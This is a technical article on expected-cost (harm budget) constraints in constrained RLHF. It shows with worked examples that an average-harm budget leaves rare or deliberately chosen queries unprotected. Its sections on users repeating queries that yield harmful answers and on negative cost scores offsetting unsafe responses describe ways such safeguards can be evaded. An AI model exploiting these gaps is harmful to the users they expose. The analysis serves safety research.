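# Expected-cost constraints on learned policies and what they guarantee for a single query

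## What does a budget on expected harm require?

A budget on expected harm limits the average harm a decision-making system does across all the situations it meets, weighted by how often each one occurs. Engineers used such limits to control networks and other systems well before 2023, when researchers began to apply them to chatbots built on language models. The developer sets the highest acceptable average harm, then trains the model to be as helpful as possible without exceeding it. However, a user often asks one question and gets one answer, and how much the limit protects that user depends on exactly what the average is taken over.

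A household goods shop might have an assistant on its website that can either answer a question or refuse it. One customer asks how to get coffee out of a tablecloth. Another asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and a full answer could prevent an accident or help someone cause harm. An assistant that refused every question would do no harm but would also be useless, so the shop has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for useful answers.

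The customer's question is a *query*, $x$, and the reply is a *response*, $y$. Together they make one *interaction*. A *policy*, $\pi(y|x)$, gives the probability of each response to each query. A language model is a policy in this sense because it picks each piece of text by chance, so the same query can produce different responses. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number for how useful a response is, and the *cost* $c(x,y)$ is a number for how harmful it is. Costs are zero or positive unless otherwise stated. The *query distribution*, $D$, gives the frequency $p(x)$ of each query $x$. The *budget*, $d$, is the highest average cost that the developer allows.

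The average cost of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]=\sum_x p(x)\,C_\pi(x),\qquad C_\pi(x)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,c(x,y).$$

The *per-query expected cost*, $C_\pi(x)$, is the average cost of the responses the policy might produce for a particular query $x$. The expected-cost constraint requires that the average of $C_\pi(x)$ over all queries, weighted by how often each query occurs, be at most $d$.

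### The constrained Markov decision process

This constraint comes from a more general theory of sequential decisions. At each step $t$ of a Markov decision process (MDP), the policy picks an action $a_t$ in the current state $s_t$, and a reward follows. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

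A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has costs as well as a reward, and a limit on each cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the definition for machine learning in terms of several cost functions, each with its own limit; the feasible policies are those whose expected discounted costs all stay within their limits. With a single non-negative cost, as in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), the problem is

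$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

$J_c(\pi)$ is one number for the whole policy. It is an expectation over the starting states, the policy's random choices and everything that happens afterwards, and the limit applies only to that expectation.

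The theory developed around engineering problems. Altman's 1999 book, which papers in this area routinely cite, treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. According to its publisher, Routledge, the controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The operator of a communication network often cares about the average, since one late packet does little damage if late packets are rare. It is less obvious that one harmful answer to a person's question does little damage if such answers are rare.

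A single question and answer is the shortest possible CMDP. The state is the query, drawn from $D$. The action is the complete response. Then the episode ends. Only the term for $t=0$ is left in each sum, and since $\gamma^0=1$ the discount factor drops out:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d.$$

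Developers have trained language models in this one-step setting, with a reward but no cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, calls its training environment a "bandit", the usual term for a decision problem with one step. The environment presents a random customer prompt, takes the response, returns a reward and ends the episode. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also treats the question as the state and the complete response, up to some maximum length, as the action.

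Other researchers treat each token, a piece of text from which the model builds its response, as a separate action. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a CMDP of this kind, in which the state is all the text so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes reward formulations at both the token and whole-response levels. If the cost attaches to the finished response and there is no discounting, both formulations give the same expected cost, and so the same constraint, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The sequential form matters when a conversation has several turns and an early response changes what the user asks next.

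### Three different limits with the same number

"The assistant's harm is at most $d$" can mean at least three things.

- **Expected-cost constraint:** $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[c(x,y)]\le d$. Over all queries and all responses, the cost averages out at $d$ or less.
- **Per-query constraint:** $C_\pi(x)\le d$ for every $x$. Whatever the query, the cost averages out at $d$ or less over the responses that the policy might give to it.
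- **Almost-sure constraint:** $c(x,y)\le d$ for every $x$ and every $y$ with $\pi(y|x)>0$. No response that the policy can give costs more than $d$. The cost of the response actually given, the *realised cost*, therefore stays within the limit with probability one.

A policy that meets the almost-sure constraint also meets the per-query constraint, because an average of numbers that are all at most $d$ is at most $d$. For the same reason, a policy that meets the per-query constraint also meets the expected-cost constraint. Neither converse is true, and the shop's assistant is a counterexample to both.

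Suppose the assistant receives only the two queries above, equally often. Answering the question about poisonous gas has a cost of 1. Answering the question about coffee has a cost of 0, and so does any refusal. The limit is $d=0.2$. Let $q$ be the probability that the assistant answers the gas question. The expected cost is then 0 for the coffee question and $q$ for the gas question, so the average is $q/2$.

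| Limit of 0.2 on | Condition on $q$ | Highest chance of answering the gas question | Harmful answers per 1,000 interactions, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| average cost | $q/2\le 0.2$ | 40% | 200 |
| per-query expected cost | $q\le 0.2$ | 20% | 100 |
| realised cost | $q=0$ | 0% | 0 |

At $q=0.4$ the assistant exactly meets the budget on average, but the expected cost for anyone who asks about gas is twice the budget. The harmless coffee question brings the average down. At $q=0.2$ the assistant also meets the per-query constraint, but one in five people who ask about gas still gets an answer with a cost of 1, five times the limit. Only a policy that always refuses the gas question meets the almost-sure constraint.

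The limit $d$ has a different role in each row. If the shop halves it to 0.1, the highest permitted $q$ halves in the first two rows but doesn't change in the third, because the cost is either 0 or 1 and any limit below 1 already rules out every harmful response. The frequencies $p(x)$ appear only in the expected-cost constraint, so if more customers start asking about gas, a policy that met that constraint last month may violate it this month even if the assistant behaves the same way.

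### How the average replaced the limit on every response

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the expected-cost constraint to language-model training in *Safe RLHF*, which was, to their knowledge, the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They wanted a model that is helpful, safe and still willing to respond, noting that a model that refuses can count as safe while being of no use. They therefore had crowdworkers rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a *cost model*, a learned scorer that stands in for the true cost.

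That cost model can give negative scores. Zero marks the border between safe and unsafe: training pushes the scores of harmful responses above it and those of harmless responses below it. The natural way to ask for a harmless assistant is therefore to ask that no response score above zero, and this is how Dai and colleagues first write their goal:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,y)\le 0\;\;\text{for all }x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x).$$

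This is an almost-sure constraint with a limit of zero. In the next paragraph they give it up. To guarantee safety for all potential responses to a prompt is, they write, "not straightforward using RL methods", and so they put the constraint into the form of an expectation, like the reward beside it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]+d\le 0.$$

Dai and colleagues call the result a surrogate objective. They say they made the change because reinforcement learning can handle an expectation. The theory of CMDPs had always used expectations too, and Dai and colleagues define constrained reinforcement learning that way earlier in the same paper. The change skips the middle constraint, a limit on $C_\pi(x)$ for each prompt, which would have averaged over responses only. The surrogate averages over prompts as well.

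The original goal was unattractive as a training problem because a limit on every response sets a separate condition for every possible text. Reinforcement learning samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy towards a better average, so it can handle a cost in the same way as a reward if only the average cost matters. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the obstacle as a search through a vast combinatorial space of responses under a cost function that has no explicit form. A language model also normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so if even one harmful text exists, the model breaks the literal constraint from the start unless something blocks that text.

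The surrogate differs from the original goal in more than its use of an average. Dai and colleagues present $d$ as a means of controlling the probability of harmful responses, but it affects that probability only through the cost scores. Suppose every harmful response scores 5 and every harmless one scores $-10$, and let $h$ be the share of harmful responses. The average cost is then $15h-10$, so the constraint holds when $h$ is at most two thirds with $d=0$, or at most one half with $d=2.5$. If harmless responses scored $-1$ instead, the average would be $6h-1$, and $d=0$ would limit $h$ to one sixth. The same $d$ can therefore allow very different rates of harm, depending on how far below zero the cost model scores harmless responses.

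The scores of 5 and $-10$ come from an example by Peng and colleagues in which a model gives one response to each of two prompts. The average cost is $-2.5$, so the model meets the expected-cost constraint even though the response that scores 5 is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation", since the negative costs of safe responses offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. With a limit of zero, this can happen only if some costs are negative. If costs were never negative, an average of at most zero would require zero cost in every interaction that can occur, and the surrogate would be as strict as the goal it replaced. With a positive budget, the surrogate is less strict than the goal even when no cost is negative, as the example of the shop's assistant shows.

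### Who still uses it

Later papers still use this formulation. Like Dai and colleagues, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) begin with a limit on every response in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. (DPO, direct preference optimization, trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model.) They note that this problem is hard to solve with neural networks and replace it with a "relaxed" one in which the average cost must be at most zero. They name four earlier papers that did the same, including *Safe RLHF*. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the expected-cost problem "the standard constrained RLHF objective" and tests its algorithm on it, using a cost model from Dai and colleagues' project.

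Some methods that do not train the language model further also use a budget on expected harm. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and steer its output with a score that combines reward and cost, for instance by picking the best of several sampled responses. The constraint behind the score is again a limit on the average cost over prompts and responses, which they call a "soft-constraint interpretation inherited from Safe RLHF".

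The sign of $d$ differs between these papers. *Safe RLHF* requires the average cost to be at most $-d$, so a larger $d$ makes the constraint stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates the same problem with an average cost of at most $d$, so increasing $d$ loosens the constraint.

Some recent work changes the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the cost constraint, then runs a statistical safety test on the finished model. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that the average is a single statistic that can miss rare catastrophes, so they constrain the whole distribution of costs relative to that of a reference model.

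*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy used during training to satisfy the constraints, including the slightly altered trial policies that its method runs to collect feedback. Earlier methods could violate a constraint temporarily before reaching a policy that met it, so this is a real gain for people who use a model during training. Each constraint is a lower limit $b$ on expected discounted harmlessness, with harmlessness $g$ between 0 and 1 at each step. This is equivalent to a CMDP budget of $1/(1-\gamma)-b$ on the cost $1-g$. The expectation is still taken over starting prompts and the policy's random choices, so at every stage of training the constraint limits average harm without separately limiting the harm in a reply to the customer who asks about poisonous gas.

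## What does the average imply for one query?

A budget on average harm does limit the harm at a particular query, provided the query is common enough and no cost is negative. The average cost is a sum with one term, $p(x)\,C_\pi(x)$, for each query. If no term is negative, no single term can exceed the whole sum, which is at most $d$. So for every query $x$

$$p(x)\,C_\pi(x)\le d,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad C_\pi(x)\le\frac{d}{p(x)}.$$

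In the shop, the question about poisonous gas makes up half of the queries and the budget is 0.2, so the question's expected cost can be at most 0.4. The assistant that answers it 40% of the time reaches that limit by using the whole budget on this question and causing no harm on any other. A policy can do the same whenever a query has sufficiently harmful responses, so the bound is tight, and nobody can prove a smaller one from $d$ and $p(x)$ alone.

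The argument requires only that the policy actually meets the budget. It applies whether a developer trained the policy or, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, steered the model's output without changing its weights. Whether a sample of interactions can show that the policy meets the budget is a separate question.

### Common and rare classes of queries

The same reasoning works for a class of queries, such as all questions about medicines. If the class $A$ has total frequency $p(A)$, the average cost within it is at most $d/p(A)$, because the harm in the class is part of the overall harm.

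In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use the same argument for methods that predict a range for an unknown value, such as a fall of 10 to 15 mmHg in a patient's blood pressure. They prove that if such ranges miss the true value at most 0.5% of the time overall, they miss it at most 5% of the time in any group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. They also point out that ranges that are right for 95% of all patients might be wrong for every patient under 25. This can happen only if under-25s make up no more than 5% of patients, which is the $d/p(A)$ bound again.

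Suppose now that costs run from 0 to 1 and the budget is $d=0.001$, or one maximally harmful response per thousand interactions.

| Share of all queries in the class | $d/p(A)$ | Highest average cost the class can have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 (no protection) |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 1 (no protection) |

No response costs more than 1, so a bound of 2 on the average cost does not restrict responses to the class that makes up 1 in 2,000 queries. The assistant could give the worst possible response to every query in that class and use only half of its budget.

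Some classes of this size matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT, or 1 in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these early estimates may change materially.

OpenAI also tested an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about mental health. Its automated evaluation scored 92% of the responses as compliant with the desired behaviour, against 27% for the version released in August 2025. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. But suppose they applied to the 0.01% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, and that each non-compliant response had a cost of 1. Those messages would have added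 0.000073 to the average cost before the update, about 7% of a budget of 0.001, and 0.000008 after it. A large improvement for people in a crisis would therefore have hardly changed the average over all messages.

### How many queries can fare badly?

The budget does guarantee that most queries have a low expected cost. Let $A$ be the class of all queries whose expected cost is at least some level $t$. The average cost within this class is then at least $t$, but it is also at most $d/p(A)$. Putting the two together gives

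$$p(A)\le\frac{d}{t}.$$

By Markov's inequality, if a non-negative expected cost averages at most $d$ across queries, weighted by how often each occurs, then at most a fraction $d/t$ of queries can have an expected cost of $t$ or more. With $d=0.001$, at most 1% of queries can have an expected cost of 0.1 or more, and at most 0.2% can reach 0.5 or more. These bounds are tight, because a policy reaches them if its expected cost is exactly $t$ on queries with total frequency $d/t$ and zero on the rest.

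At $t=1$, the inequality allows a set of queries with total frequency $d$ to receive maximally harmful responses every time. If $d = 0.001$ and an assistant gets a million queries a day, that is 1,000 such responses each day. reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report that relays the company's figures, put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 3 billion user messages a day when it had about 700 million users. With that traffic, the same limit would allow 3 million maximally harmful responses a day.

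The 1,000 responses could be distributed differently across users. One policy might give a harmful response to any query with probability 0.001. Another might always respond harmfully to 0.1% of queries and harmlessly to the rest. Both policies have the same average cost and produce about the same number of harmful responses. A user who gets a harmful answer from the first policy will almost certainly get a harmless one by asking again, but repeating one of the 0.1% of queries to the second policy will always produce a harmful answer.

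Markov's inequality also applies to the realised cost of a fixed query. The chance of a response that costs $t$ or more is at most $C_\pi(x)/t$, and so at most $d/(p(x)\,t)$. For a query that makes up half the traffic, the chance of a response with a cost of 1 is therefore at most 1 in 500. The worst response is unlikely even for a query this common, but the budget doesn't rule it out.

If all anyone knows about a user is that their query comes from $D$, the average does protect them, in that their expected harm is at most $d$. An insurer who covers every user is in this position, and so is someone who has yet to decide what to ask. But once the user has a question, the relevant number is $C_\pi(x)$ for that question. Barber and colleagues similarly point out that a patient who gets a bad prediction is not comforted by knowing that another patient's very precise one makes up for it.

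### Questions that nobody else asks

If a query $x$ has probability zero under $D$, its term in the average is zero whatever the policy does. The policy could respond with maximal harm every time without changing the average. The constraint therefore places no bound on $C_\pi(x)$, however small the budget.

Prediction has a similar problem when the inputs are continuous measurements, since each exact value then has probability zero. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that, without assumptions about the data, a method that guarantees its accuracy at almost every point has to give ranges of infinite expected length at almost all such values. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) treats this as a fundamental limit and describes relaxed guarantees researchers have tried instead. That limit comes from what a method can learn from data, whereas the gap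 between a budget's average and a single query remains even if the developer knows the average cost exactly.

Prompts to a language model are text, so a particular prompt may have positive probability, but for most prompts of any length that probability is tiny. With $d=0.001$ and costs up to 1, the bound $d/p(x)$ for a single prompt is useful only if that exact prompt makes up more than one in a thousand queries. For a prompt that occurs once in a billion queries, the bound is a million. In practice, the budget can therefore give useful bounds only for classes of queries.

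Every query belongs to many classes, and each gives a different bound. Suppose that 20% of a larger shop's queries are about cleaning, 0.5% are about mixing cleaning products, and 0.05% are about mixtures that give off poisonous gas. With a budget of 0.001, the bounds are 0.005, 0.2 and 2. All of them are correct, but the lowest is the least informative about a customer who asks about gas, because it averages that customer with many people who ask about stains. Barber and colleagues note that a patient would typically want accuracy among patients similar to themselves. Even the class of mixing questions may be too broad for that, because the assistant could always respond with maximal harm to one fifth of them and still meet the budget.

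A developer could try to protect rare classes by shrinking the budget. Setting $d=0.1\times 0.0005=0.00005$, a twentieth of the original budget, ensures an average cost of at most 0.1 in every class that makes up at least 1 in 2,000 queries. Barber and colleagues examine the equivalent strategy for prediction and find it unsatisfactory because the ranges generally become extremely wide. They prove that no method that must work for every possible distribution can do substantially better.

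The theorem does not carry over to budgets on harm. A policy with an expected cost of 0.1 at every query also keeps the average at 0.1 in every class, but the reduced budget would rule out this policy because its overall average is 2,000 times that budget. Shrinking the budget is therefore a needlessly strict way to protect rare classes if a developer can limit the cost of each class or query directly.

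### When the mix of queries changes

The bounds so far use the frequencies under $D$, but people may ask different things once the model is in use. Let $p'(x)$ be the new frequencies, and suppose that no query is more than $\kappa$ times as frequent as before, so that $p'(x)\le\kappa\,p(x)$ for every $x$. If the policy stays the same and costs are non-negative, then

$$\sum_x p'(x)\,C_\pi(x)\;\le\;\kappa\sum_x p(x)\,C_\pi(x)\;\le\;\kappa d.$$

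If the share of customers who ask the shop's assistant about gas rises from a half to three quarters, $\kappa$ is 1.5 and the average cost can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.3. The assistant that answers 40% of the gas questions reaches 0.3. In general, the average cost rises most when a policy concentrates its harm on a few queries and those queries become $\kappa$ times as frequent.

The mix of users often changes without anyone intending harm. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups, more use in more countries and a rising share of users with typically feminine names. OpenAI gives no frequencies for individual queries, so nobody can calculate $\kappa$ from this report. For a broad group whose share rises from about half to somewhat more, the ratio of new share to old is close to 1. The ratio for a particular question can be far larger,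 for instance when a news event prompts many people to ask about something almost nobody asked about before.

The difficulty with $\kappa$ is that one query can determine it. Suppose that a class of queries grows from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the rest of the traffic keeps its proportions. Then $\kappa$ is 1,000, and with $d=0.001$ the bound $\kappa d$ is 1, which is vacuous, even though 99.9% of the traffic is almost the same as before.

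Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, give a family of bounds that can handle such cases better. Rényi divergences measure how far apart two distributions are, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight the largest ratios get. For costs from 0 to 1, their result with $\alpha=2$ gives

$$\sum_x p'(x)\,C_\pi(x)\le\sqrt{R\,d},\qquad R=\sum_x\frac{p'(x)^2}{p(x)}.$$

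In the example, $R$ is about 2 and the bound is about 0.045, which is nontrivial but loose. Bounding the two parts of the traffic separately gives a tighter limit of about 0.002, since the enlarged class can contribute at most 0.001 and the remainder at most about 0.001. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the bound from Mansour and colleagues becomes $\kappa d$. They also show that their bounds are almost tight by constructing a new distribution in which the inputs a model gets wrong are more frequent.

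Researchers who study learning against an opponent sometimes limit $\kappa$ by assumption. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) considers an opponent who can make any set of inputs at most $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a base distribution, so $\kappa=1/\sigma$. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) shows that when the base distribution is uniform, every distribution the opponent can choose is a mixture of uniform distributions over sets that contain a share $\sigma$ of the inputs.

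The most harmful choice is therefore to concentrate on the one set of that size where the policy does worst. With $\kappa=100$, the opponent sends only the worst 1% of queries, whose average cost is at most 0.1, as in the table for a class of that size. (The average over a worst fraction is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which other methods constrain directly.)

### When someone chooses the query

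A person chooses what to ask instead of sampling from $D$. If they always ask $x$, its frequency among their queries is 1, whereas under $D$ it is $p(x)$. The ratio is $\kappa=1/p(x)$, so the bound $\kappa d$ becomes $d/p(x)$, the same as for a single query. The budget gives no protection when $p(x)$ is at most $d$ and the maximum cost is 1.

This need not involve bad intentions. Someone with a rare illness may ask about it every day, and the answers they get don't depend on how few other people ask. Someone who wants a harmful response can also look at the responses, drop the queries that fail and repeat those that work. Assuming that $\kappa$ is small may be reasonable for the combined traffic of many independent users, but it isn't for one person, who need not ask questions in the same proportions as other people.

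A determined user can also raise the overall average. If one account sends 1% of all queries and every response it gets has a cost of 1, the average cost in deployment is at least 0.01, ten times a budget of 0.001, even though the policy still meets the budget under $D$.

Developers have some control over $D$ during training and can include more of the queries that worry them. From the second round of training, Dai and colleagues had researchers look for prompts that produced harmful responses, and added these prompts to the training prompts. If costs are non-negative, this tightens the bound for the added prompts.

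Suppose a class makes up 1% of queries in use but half of those in training, and the policy meets a budget of 0.001 on the training mix. The average cost within the class is then at most 0.002, provided the queries within it keep the same proportions. If the class had also made up 1% of training queries, the bound would have been 0.1. However, overrepresenting the class in training weakens the bound on the overall average cost in use from 0.001 to 0.00198, because the other queries are 1.98 times as frequent in use as in training.

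However, this only works for classes of queries that someone included in the training mix. Even within such an enlarged class, a person looking for a harmful response can choose a query that remains rare. The bound for that query is still $d/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is now its frequency in training.

### What happens if costs can be negative?

All of these bounds rely on the fact that no query can bring the total below zero. Suppose instead that costs can be negative but never lower than $-m$, where $m$ is a positive number. Adding $m$ to every cost makes them all non-negative and raises the limit on their average to $d+m$. The original argument then applies to the shifted costs, and subtracting $m$ at the end gives

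$$C_\pi(x)\le\frac{d+m}{p(x)}-m.$$

This bound is also tight. A policy reaches it by giving responses with a cost of $-m$ to every query except $x$ and letting the expected cost on $x$ be as high as the constraint then allows. The other two bounds weaken in the same way. The share of queries with an expected cost of at least $t$, for positive $t$, can be as high as $(d+m)/(t+m)$, and the average cost after a change of distribution can be as high as $\kappa(d+m)-m$.

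Even a small $m$ makes a large difference when the budget is 0.001 and the highest cost is 1.

| Lowest possible cost | Bound for half the traffic | Bound for 1% of traffic | A class gets some protection only if its share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| −0.01 | 0.012 | none | 1.1% |
| −0.1 | 0.102 | none | 9.2% |
| −1 | none | none | 50.05% |

The last row is close to the setting of Du and colleagues, who assume that costs lie between $-C^{\max}$ and $C^{\max}$ and require an average of at most zero. The bound for a class $A$ is then $C^{\max}\,(1/p(A)-1)$. If the class makes up half the traffic or less, this bound is at least $C^{\max}$, the highest possible cost, so the constraint alone implies nothing about the class.

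If costs have no lower limit, a constraint on the average cost does not bound the cost of any query that makes up less than all of the traffic. For example, suppose a query makes up 1 in 1,000 of all queries and its response has a cost of 1,000. If every other response has a cost of −1.001, the average is about zero. If the query's response had a cost of a million instead, the average would still be about zero if every other response had a cost of about −1,001.

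The cost model in *Safe RLHF* has no stated lower limit on its scores, and its training loss does not impose one. For a response that crowdworkers label harmless, part of the loss is $-\log\sigma(-c)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This term keeps falling as the score $c$ falls, but it is already only about 0.007 at a score of −5 and about 0.00005 at −10. A trained cost model may therefore stay within a moderate range on ordinary responses. But the bound needs a value of $m$ that holds for every response the policy can give, and the lowest score in a test set does not establish one.

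It is also odd to let a score far below zero offset a positive one. The low score may reflect the cost model's high confidence that a response is harmless, but a harmless answer about coffee stains does not undo the damage from an answer about poisonous gas. Peng and colleagues avoid such safety compensation in their training objective by counting every negative score as zero. If a policy keeps the average of those adjusted costs at or below $d$, then $m$ is zero and the bound for a query is again $d/p(x)$.

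## Where does an optimal policy spend its harm budget?

A policy can meet the budget by spreading its harm thinly across many queries or by concentrating it on a few. Training searches for the policy with the highest reward within the budget, and that policy places its harm where each unit adds the most reward.

### The rule for answering

Consider a policy that can only answer or refuse. Refusing has a reward and a cost of zero. Answering query $x$ has a reward $r(x)$ and a cost $c(x)$, and the policy does so with probability $a(x)$. The one-step problem is then

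$$\max_{a}\;\sum_x p(x)\,a(x)\,r(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x p(x)\,a(x)\,c(x)\le d,\qquad 0\le a(x)\le 1.$$

This is a linear programme because the average reward and the average cost are both weighted sums of the probabilities $a(x)$. Without the budget, a developer could choose each $a(x)$ separately. The budget links these choices because harm in one answer reduces the harm allowed in others.

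The Lagrangian replaces that limit with a price. The Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda\ge 0$, is the amount of reward that the optimisation charges for one unit of cost:

$$L(a,\lambda)=\sum_x p(x)\,a(x)\,r(x)+\lambda\Big(d-\sum_x p(x)\,a(x)\,c(x)\Big)=\lambda d+\sum_x p(x)\,a(x)\big[r(x)-\lambda c(x)\big].$$

Once $\lambda$ is fixed, each query has its own term in the sum, so the best policy answers when $r(x)-\lambda c(x)$ is positive and refuses when it is negative. If it is zero, both choices are equally good. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) derives the same rule for a company deciding which customers get a promotion. For each customer, the company picks the action with the highest value after subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost.

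A policy that follows the rule and spends exactly $d$ solves the original problem. No policy has a higher Lagrangian, and its Lagrangian equals its reward because it has no unspent budget. Any other policy within the budget has zero or more left unspent, so its reward is at most its own Lagrangian and therefore no higher than the reward of the policy that follows the rule. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe" because it may not find a solution to every problem, but any solution it finds is a true one.

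For queries with a positive cost, the rule amounts to answering when $r(x)/c(x)$ is greater than $\lambda$. This is the solution to the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with a weight limit and may take part of an item. The solution, which Thomas (2010) attributes to Dantzig in 1957, is to take items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight until the bag is full. Here a type of query is an item with value $p(x)r(x)$ and weight $p(x)c(x)$. The frequency $p(x)$ cancels in the ratio, so it affects only how much of the budget a query uses, not its place in the order.

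*Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) proves the rule for medical and commercial treatments and illustrates it with a hospital short of intensive-care beds. Some patients gain 10 percentage points in their chance of survival but need a bed for 20 days. Others gain 5 points and need a bed for 5 days. The hospital saves twice as many lives per bed-day if it admits the second group.

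Ranking by benefit per bed-day makes sense because the hospital owns all the beds and one bed-day is as good as another. Harms to different users aren't interchangeable in this way. Kalashnov and colleagues add in a footnote that a policymaker who worries about harm to certain subgroups should consider other objectives.

### Four types of query

Suppose the shop's assistant now receives four types of query and has a harm budget of $d=0.010$. Questions about poisonous gas are rare, and answering one has a cost of 0.50. The reward for answering is high because the answer could prevent a serious accident.

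| Type | Frequency | Reward for answering | Cost of answering | Reward per unit of cost | Budget needed to answer always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coffee stains | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | 0 |
| B: bleach | 0.20 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.004 |
| C: drain cleaner | 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.008 |
| D: poisonous gas | 0.01 | 10 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.005 |

An assistant that answered everything would earn an average reward of 1.09 at an average cost of 0.017, which is too much. The knapsack rule starts with type A, which costs nothing. Type B comes next and uses 0.004. Type D follows with 0.005, which leaves 0.001. Type C would need 0.008, so the assistant can answer only an eighth of those queries, or 12.5%, which it picks by chance. The average reward is

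$$0.71+0.20+0.01\times 10+0.125\times 0.08=1.02.$$

The Lagrange multiplier is $\lambda=10$, the ratio for type C, where the budget runs out. With this multiplier, the terms of the Lagrangian are 0.10 for $\lambda d$, 0.71 for A, 0.16 for B, zero for C and 0.05 for D. They add up to 1.02, which confirms that no policy within the budget achieves more.

People who ask about poisonous gas face an expected cost of 0.50, fifty times the budget. They send 1% of the queries but account for half of the average cost. Their expected cost would be the same without a budget. The optimal policy lowers the average from 0.017 to 0.010 entirely by reducing harm from questions about drain cleaner, where an answer is only a fifth as harmful as one about poisonous gas.

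A smaller budget doesn't necessarily help them either.

| Budget | λ | B answers | C answers | D answers | Expected cost for D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| 0.010 | 10 | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 0.002 | 50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.81 |

Lowering the budget does not benefit type D until the budget falls below 0.009, because the assistant gives up the answers about drain cleaner first. At a budget of 0.005, the expected cost for D is still twenty times the budget.

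The result also depends heavily on the reward for D. If that reward were 4.9 instead of 10, the ratio for D would be 9.8, just below the ratio for C. The assistant would then refuse every question about poisonous gas and answer 75% of those about drain cleaner. At a reward of 5.1, it would answer every question about poisonous gas, and the expected cost for the users who ask them would rise from zero to 0.50.

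Reward models may not measure such differences well. Dai and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other. If refusing has a reward of zero, a reward of 4.9 means that people prefer the answer to a refusal in 99.3% of comparisons, and 5.1 means 99.4%. These scores also reflect how consistently people prefer an answer, which can differ from how much good it does.

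### What if the assistant can give a partial answer?

A language model can do more than answer in full or refuse. It might warn a customer never to mix certain products but leave out what gas they produce and how much. With several options per query, the rule for a fixed $\lambda$ is to choose the response with the highest $r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)$.

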